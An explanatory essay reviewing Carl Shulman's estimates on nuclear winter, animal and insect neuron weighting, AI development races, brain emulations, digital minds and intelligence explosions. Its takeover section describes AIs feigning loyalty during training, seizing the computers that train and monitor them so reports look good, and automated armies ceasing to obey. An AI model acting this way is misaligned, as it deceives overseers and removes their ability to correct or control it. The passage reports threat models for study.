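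Six months later, Shulman interviewed Luke Oman, a climate scientist and co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, about the risk of human extinction. The blog's copy of the interview, *Nuclear winter and human extinction*, is a cross-post from Overcoming Bias. Oman estimated a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 that nobody would survive the study's worst case, in which burning cities put 150 million tons of soot into the air.

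Oman, who had never made such an estimate before, compared nuclear winter to the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which humans survived, though perhaps in small numbers. Shulman pressed him on whether nuclear winter might be worse. Oman put the chance of that at 20 to 30% in the Northern Hemisphere but only 1 to 5% in the Southern, where he expected people to live on fish and poorer harvests. If all the extinction risk comes from a southern climate worse than Toba's, his figures imply that humanity would have at least a 99% chance of surviving such a climate. He also conceded that newer work suggested Toba had cooled the world less than he had assumed. In that case, surviving Toba is weaker evidence that humans could survive a nuclear winter, and the risk is higher.

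The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the greatest uncertainty at the start of the causal chain, in the fires and their emissions, and at the end, in how people and ecosystems respond. Oman's estimate leaves out the first uncertainty because it assumes a given amount of soot, and Shulman's food total leaves out the second because it assumes orderly sharing. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as divided. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies want researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is sensible for most planning, but estimating the risk of extinction requires studying the extreme cases.

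Research on food has moved from counting stores to producing new food. Much of it comes from ALLFED, an organisation co-founded by David Denkenberger, who offered Shulman help in the comments in 2012. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes ALLFED's work on "resilient foods", which could make up for huge losses in normal production, and calls for pilot field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions. A disaster lasting several years, which the stores Shulman considered could not cover, therefore looks more survivable in principle, but there is little evidence from actual fields.

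### Brains, neurons and insects

In September 2013 Shulman used public figures to compare the total brain mass of humans with that of the land animals they farm. He multiplied each population by the weight of a typical brain. About 7.1 billion people, at 1,350 grams each, accounted for 90% of the combined mass. Cows had 6%, pigs and sheep between 1% and 2% each, and 20.7 billion chickens, at 4 grams each, had 0.8%. He later added neuron counts, which lowered the share for cows and left chickens at about 0.8% of the human total.

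Shulman offered the table as a reference for people already interested in the question, although one commenter saw it as a serious challenge to veganism as an ethical priority. The table cannot settle whether veganism should be a priority, because that depends on how many animals a given effort reaches, which the table does not cover. A human has about 385 times as many neurons as a chicken, so even someone who weights animals strictly by neurons could rank a campaign that spares 1,000 hens some misery above one that spares a single person the same amount.

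In a second post, from November 2015, Shulman tested such weights on much smaller animals. The philosopher William MacAskill had suggested the logarithm of neural mass as a rough guide to the importance of an animal's experiences, and others had proposed the square root. These rules give small brains more weight than a simple neuron count does. Shulman assumed 100,000 neurons for a typical insect, 200 million for a chicken and 3 billion for a cow.

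| Weighting | Insects equal to one chicken | Insects equal to one cow |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Square root | 45 | 173 |
| Logarithm | 1.66 | 1.90 (4.48 in the post) |

There are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal, and most farmed land animals are chickens. At 200,000 insects per chicken, the insects count for 100 times as much as the chickens on a straight neuron count, and for far more under the other two rules. All cows together have about as many neurons as all chickens, so including cows halves the straight-count ratio to about 50. In a small survey that Shulman cites, seven of 13 experts put the chance that insects can suffer at between 20% and 50%. Discounting the ratio of 50 by a 20% chance would still leave the insects counting for about ten times as much as the chickens and cows.

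The figure of 4.48 for cattle is a mistake. The logarithms are 9.48 for a cow and 5 for an insect, and Shulman seems to have subtracted them instead of dividing. The mistake does not undermine his argument, because the correct ratio of 1.90 makes a cow worth fewer insects, which slightly favours his conclusion.

A deeper problem with the logarithm is that its ratios depend on the unit. Counting neurons in thousands makes a chicken worth 2.65 insects instead of 1.66. MacAskill himself soon decided, after considering insects, that the rule fitted his intuitions badly.

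Commenters objected to counting neurons at all. One pointed out that cutting a brain into single neurons surely destroys its value, yet a square-root rule would make the separated neurons of a human brain worth about 290,000 times the original. The same commenter imagined a huge artificial brain, wired at random, that had no experience. Another replied that the count might still be a crude guide among ordinary animals, whose brains are not random. Readers of the 2013 post had also noted that much brain tissue runs the body without any feeling, and that small brains may use a larger share of their tissue for emotion. These objections rule out any precise exchange rate. They also apply to the "neuron-equivalents" in Shulman's earlier comparison of pain and pleasure per joule.

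In any case, Shulman concluded in 2015 only that people who held these views should either change their weights or take farming's effects on wild insects more seriously. They would then need to know whether farming increases or reduces the number of insects and whether an insect's life is worth living, and neuron counts don't show either. If insects' lives are not worth living, destroying habitat could count in farming's favour.

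### A life saved 10,000 years ago

In October 2018, Shulman returned to the effects of choices on later populations. He estimated that saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago would have led to hundreds of additional human lives by today. The survivor would have added a little to the economy and to the slow build-up of technology, so the large modern population would have arrived slightly sooner.

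A rough calculation shows how the number gets so large. DeLong's *Guesstimating Typical Living Standards in the Agrarian Age* puts the world's population at perhaps 5 million at that time. If one extra person added one five-millionth to the progress of a 25-year generation, everything later happened about two and a half minutes sooner. Across the 8 billion people now alive, that adds up to 40,000 extra years of life, or nearly 600 lives of 70 years.

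People in the past were poorer than people today, but the difference in population was greater than the difference in wealth. Shulman concludes that their opportunities to do good by saving lives may have been closer to ours than people tend to think. When land and food were plentiful, a survivor's descendants could also multiply quickly. In a companion post two days later, he argues that an ancient inventor could have done many times more long-run good than someone who rescued a child, because ancient societies put very little effort into innovation.

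The estimate assumes that more people will ever live if the population reaches modern levels earlier, but the economist Kevin Kuruc (2024) shows why this may be wrong. In standard models where ideas drive economic growth, a larger population makes the same history happen faster, which can leave each life no better than before. Whether this adds lives depends on what causes human extinction. If extinction comes on a fixed date, such as the death of the Sun, reaching modern levels sooner leaves time for more people to live. If it comes from a dangerous invention that arrives after a certain amount of human thought, faster progress also brings extinction sooner.

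The calculation also applies poorly to a child saved today. Where parents already choose small families, those whose child survives tend to have about one fewer birth, so the population hardly changes. Shulman warns that faster growth is unusually easy to pass down the centuries, while attempts to shape the character of a later society tend to fade.

### The odds of becoming Prime Minister

Shulman made one of his most detailed estimates from public records in *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?*, which he wrote for 80,000 Hours in February 2012, before he had a blog. He began with all Britons and narrowed the group step by step. About 1 Briton in 20,000 is, was or will be a Member of Parliament. The odds are nearer 1 in 500 for an Oxford graduate, and perhaps 1 in 125 for someone who took the university's degree in philosophy, politics and economics.

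To find people who wanted a political career, Shulman looked up 22 former presidents of Oxford's student union and its main debating society, from 1974 onward. Ten had pursued politics, and four of those won seats in the House of Commons. He could not trace some of the others, and assumed that half of them had tried and failed. Adding these two gives four successes in 12 attempts, which matches his estimate of 1 in 3. He then guessed that such a president, once in Parliament, had up to a 1 in 100 chance of becoming Prime Minister. That gives a president still at Oxford about a 1 in 300 chance of becoming Prime Minister.

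With 12 cases, the true chance of a seat could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 2 in 3. The chance of becoming Prime Minister is even less certain, since the estimate rests largely on the education of the 21 Prime Ministers since 1901 and not on a count of former presidents. The numbers do show that a small group of students had odds thousands of times better than the average citizen's. Shulman did not conclude that they should all go into politics, because a Prime Minister has so much influence that the best causes might not be able to use all of it. He left the question of how valuable the job is for later.

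## Shulman's papers and interviews on AI

In his work on AI, Shulman used short models and quick estimates from public data, much as he did in his blog posts. He published the results in papers and explained them in podcast interviews, though some of the ideas also appear on the blog.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

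Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds risk in cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n with n teams. Teams stop cutting when the loss equals the gain, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

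When enmity (e) and µ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 80% for five teams. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team case with e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. The chance is also 67% if everyone's capability is public, because a leader with a close rival has to take risks to stay ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also hinder the trust that lowers enmity.

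Nobody can measure e or µ for real companies, so the model is useful mainly for showing which changes raise or lower the risk. Even the direction of some effects depends on the details. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. The model also assumes that every team judges its own risk correctly, so a team that underestimated the danger would cut more corners than the formula predicts.

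### The economics of copied minds

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked what would happen to a labour market once people could copy workers like software. If, for example, an emulated worker earned $50 an hour and ran on hardware that rented for $1, making more copies would be profitable until falling wages met rising rents. Each emulation would then earn just enough to pay for its hardware, so a line of copies that was even 10% more productive could bid 10% more for hardware and price out its competitors.

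Shulman argued that the winners would probably be "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. He thought this might increase output severalfold on the same hardware. The group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only those that learned best. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist both practices.

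Shulman cited a survey of philosophers as evidence that some minds would cooperate. More than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and exactly copied elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. He pointed out that the copy in that question is the person's successor, whereas a deleted worker leaves behind only sibling copies that never had its latest experiences.

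A government could staff its police and army with copies of one loyal mind, and replace each copy before its loyalties had time to change. That could preserve a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Two states that distrust each other could also enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from both sides. Shulman thought these possibilities made a single world authority easier to create, which would raise the risk of an authority with bad values but lower the risk of unlimited competition removing everything people value from the future. One of his examples was space colonists that waste almost all their resources on speed, a worry he partly answered in his 2012 post on the Eudaimonians and the Locusts.

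In January 2010 Shulman gave an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, in which he applied the argument to intelligent software in general, not just emulations.

### What digital minds could claim

If copied minds can be conscious, people also have to decide what they owe them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) define a "super-beneficiary" as a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify, so that the conclusion does not depend on one theory of well-being. Some simply involve needing fewer resources. For example, if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life.

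Shulman and Bostrom reuse the evolutionary argument from the blog's March 2012 post to suggest that designed minds could feel pleasures as intense as the worst pains. They also return to the problem raised in the 2015 post on insects: if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to run it, huge numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare, and insects' welfare may already outweigh humanity's.

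If digital minds qualify for a universal basic income and can copy themselves quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Paying according to benefit would be no better for humans, because the money that supports a human for one more day might support a digital mind for another year. If digital minds can also vote, whoever can afford the most copies could win every election.

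*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that the paper seems to conflate two claims. A super-beneficiary is an individual that gains a great deal from resources, but the first item on the paper's list is that digital minds can reproduce quickly, which gives them a strong claim only as a group. The objection is right about the definition, but it matters less for the policy argument, because the number of digital minds alone would be enough to exhaust a basic income.

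Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could also do very well if digital minds made the world much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times today's total wealth.

The hard part is making the bargain last when humans are a tiny minority. One proposal is to ensure that most of the digital minds people create want to uphold it, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that engineering consent may be objectionable in itself. They are more comfortable with limits on copying. They argue that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would restrict that too, and might make people share one vote among all their duplicates.

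### When AI improves AI

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first half of a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from June 2023, Shulman described how AI progress might speed itself up. He began with figures from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Over the period it covers, the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold (about 20 doublings), while the labour needed to keep improving chips rose 18-fold (just over four doublings).

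Shulman took the 18-fold increase as a sign that progress would not run out in a world where AI does the research, because doubling the computing power also doubles the number of AI researchers it can run. People often cite the same increase as a sign that progress will run out. Suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. If the workforce also doubles each time, each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if k is below 2 and slows down if k is above 2.

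The chip figures imply a k of about 1.16. For software, Shulman suggested 1.25 to 1.35. He took the doubling time of software progress to be eight months. If AI did all the research and k were 1.25, the next doublings would take five months, then about three, then about two. He expected software to lead because a better program can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design takes months to manufacture and doesn't improve existing ones.

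The loop can start before AI matches people at everything. Shulman sets the threshold at a 50 to 100% increase in researchers' productivity from AI, which could cut the doubling time from eight months to four. Weak systems could reach it by making thousands of attempts at small problems, or by writing programming exercises for themselves and checking the answers automatically. An AI with all human abilities and no glaring weaknesses would come much later, "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion".

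Shulman added the caveat that any other input the research needs could become a bottleneck. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 20% because they have to wait for experiments to finish. Each doubling then takes k/1.2 times as long as the last, so software progress slows down even at his optimistic figure of k = 1.25. He agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive, and hoped AI could learn research skills from smaller problems. He also said progress could stall if training runs costing around $100 billion did not produce AI that could drive the loop, because investment could then no longer grow much faster than the economy.

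### Robots and industry

Shulman then moved in the interview from software to factories. He noted that the world made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but more than 60 million cars. Judging by weight, a car industry converted to making robots could produce about a billion human-sized ones a year. Until there were enough robots, people could do the physical work while AI directed them through phones and headsets.

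He then asked how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself. A $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year pays for itself within months. Doubling all of industry in a year is harder, because a factory that now spreads its cost over ten years would have to earn most of it back in one. Shulman thought this might raise capital costs tenfold, but that mass production, better designs and not having to pay skilled workers could lower other costs by about as much. He concluded that the number of robots could double in less than a year, and later in months.

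This is much less certain than the estimate for chips, because it depends on two rough tenfold changes cancelling out. Shulman also pointed to fruit flies, which can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. They show that physics allows fast reproduction, but they grow from existing food and need no mines or power stations.

### How AI could take over

Most of Shulman's account of an AI takeover is in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of his interview with Patel. Training rewards behaviour that human evaluators approve of, so an AI with hostile goals may behave just like a loyal one while people can still correct it. Shulman thought people could suffer the decisive loss of control early, without noticing, if AI systems took over the computers used to train and monitor them. Reports would still look good, and people would go on building data centres and factories for the systems. Governments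 that feared their rivals might also build automated armies, and discover the problem only when those armies stopped obeying.

Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover by AI at one in four or one in five, "depending on the day". He might have said 10% in the 2000s, when he hoped for several more decades of preparation. His estimate is far below that of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Shulman described as 95% or more.

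Part of his reason is that AIs would find it unusually hard to conspire. If people check 1,000 random samples of an AI's work and retrain it on what they find, they change every later copy, whereas police who catch one criminal don't change the others. But this protection works only while people control the computers and can recognise bad work. Shulman also hoped for an AI lie detector, which researchers could train on examples of AIs doing their best to deceive.

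Competition could leave too little time for any of this. Shulman told Patel that companies within months of each other in AI development would be tempted to take risks because a competitor would take them anyway, much as in the 2013 model. He wanted governments to limit the race, though he thought they might well misjudge how much safety was enough.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

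Shulman had already argued that the case for reducing such risks does not require any special concern for the far future. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), he noted that US government agencies would spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life. At that price, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, even without counting future generations.

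The result depends heavily on the probability. Shulman put the chance of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a million per century. If such an impact killed every American, the expected loss would be $1.3 billion a century, which justifies a modest telescope programme. Cutting one percentage point from the chance that AI kills everyone would be worth $13 trillion. The method works best for small changes in risk, since no government could pay $1,300 trillion, more than 50 times US economic output in 2021.

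Elliott Thornley and Shulman developed the argument in a later paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that the US government would spend much more on preventing catastrophes if it followed standard cost-benefit analysis. They advise people who care about the far future to press for spending on that basis, because a democracy should not impose heavy costs on citizens for the sake of a moral view that most of them reject. This position is more cautious than the expected-value arguments on the blog, which rely heavily on the number of future people.

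### The economy and government after human-level AI

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, Shulman supposed that AI could match the best human professionals on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Capturing 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body.

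Shulman valued the AI labour at more than $50 billion a year per person. At the wage he assumed, $100 an hour, the total is closer to $44 billion even if the AI works every hour of the year. Both figures use today's prices, which would collapse if so much labour were available, so the calculation is better evidence about physical limits than about incomes.

Shulman was not very worried about unemployment. If output rose a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same share of it, people could live very well without wages. That assumes citizens keep enough political power to receive the money, which his own account of loyal machine armies puts in doubt. He told Patel that rulers have always needed soldiers and police drawn from the population, and that AI could remove that check.

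Shulman also argued that states should set up the means to regulate AI years ahead, because if software progress began doubling every few months, there would be no time to negotiate treaties or work out where the world's AI chips were. He was doubtful about pausing early, telling 80,000 Hours in the second part of the interview that a pause would achieve far more once AI had spectacular abilities, and that a voluntary pause before then might use up the willingness to pause later.

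### Bottlenecks and the pace of change

Economists' usual objection to explosive growth is that the slowest tasks limit the rest. If AI made nine tenths of a job instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the work would go only ten times faster. Shulman accepts that this explains the past. Computers took over arithmetic long ago, but a billion times more arithmetic was not worth a billion times as much, because everything else stayed slow. He told 80,000 Hours that each doubling of computing power had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly a fifth of a doubling.

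He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI learns to do the remaining tasks. He answered the claim that people will always want a human for some jobs with the example of a robot nanny that would be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of children and cost almost nothing. He doubted that many parents would work all day to pay for a human who did the job worse. He thought local building rules might slow growth, but a country that relaxed them could grow so rich that others would follow. He therefore disagrees with the economists mainly about whether any essential task will remain slow. He admitted to Patel that his views were "contrarian and not widely held", and that stock prices did not reflect anything like the growth he described.

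Shulman described the point to watch for as a fall in the doubling time of software progress from eight months to four. That fall would not by itself show that the loop can sustain itself. Speed would also double once if AI had made researchers far more productive but bottlenecks had absorbed most of the gain. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how much the effective research workforce had grown and whether the next doublings take less time.

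Shulman's early examples of AI training itself, such as writing and testing programs, are easy to check automatically, but the choice of a research direction is not. Organisations may be a greater obstacle to the later stages he describes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of human and organisational change limits how quickly AI affects the economy. A company can update its software overnight, but owners, workers and governments must agree to turn car factories into robot factories. Even in the Second World War, Shulman told Patel, converting American industry took several years.
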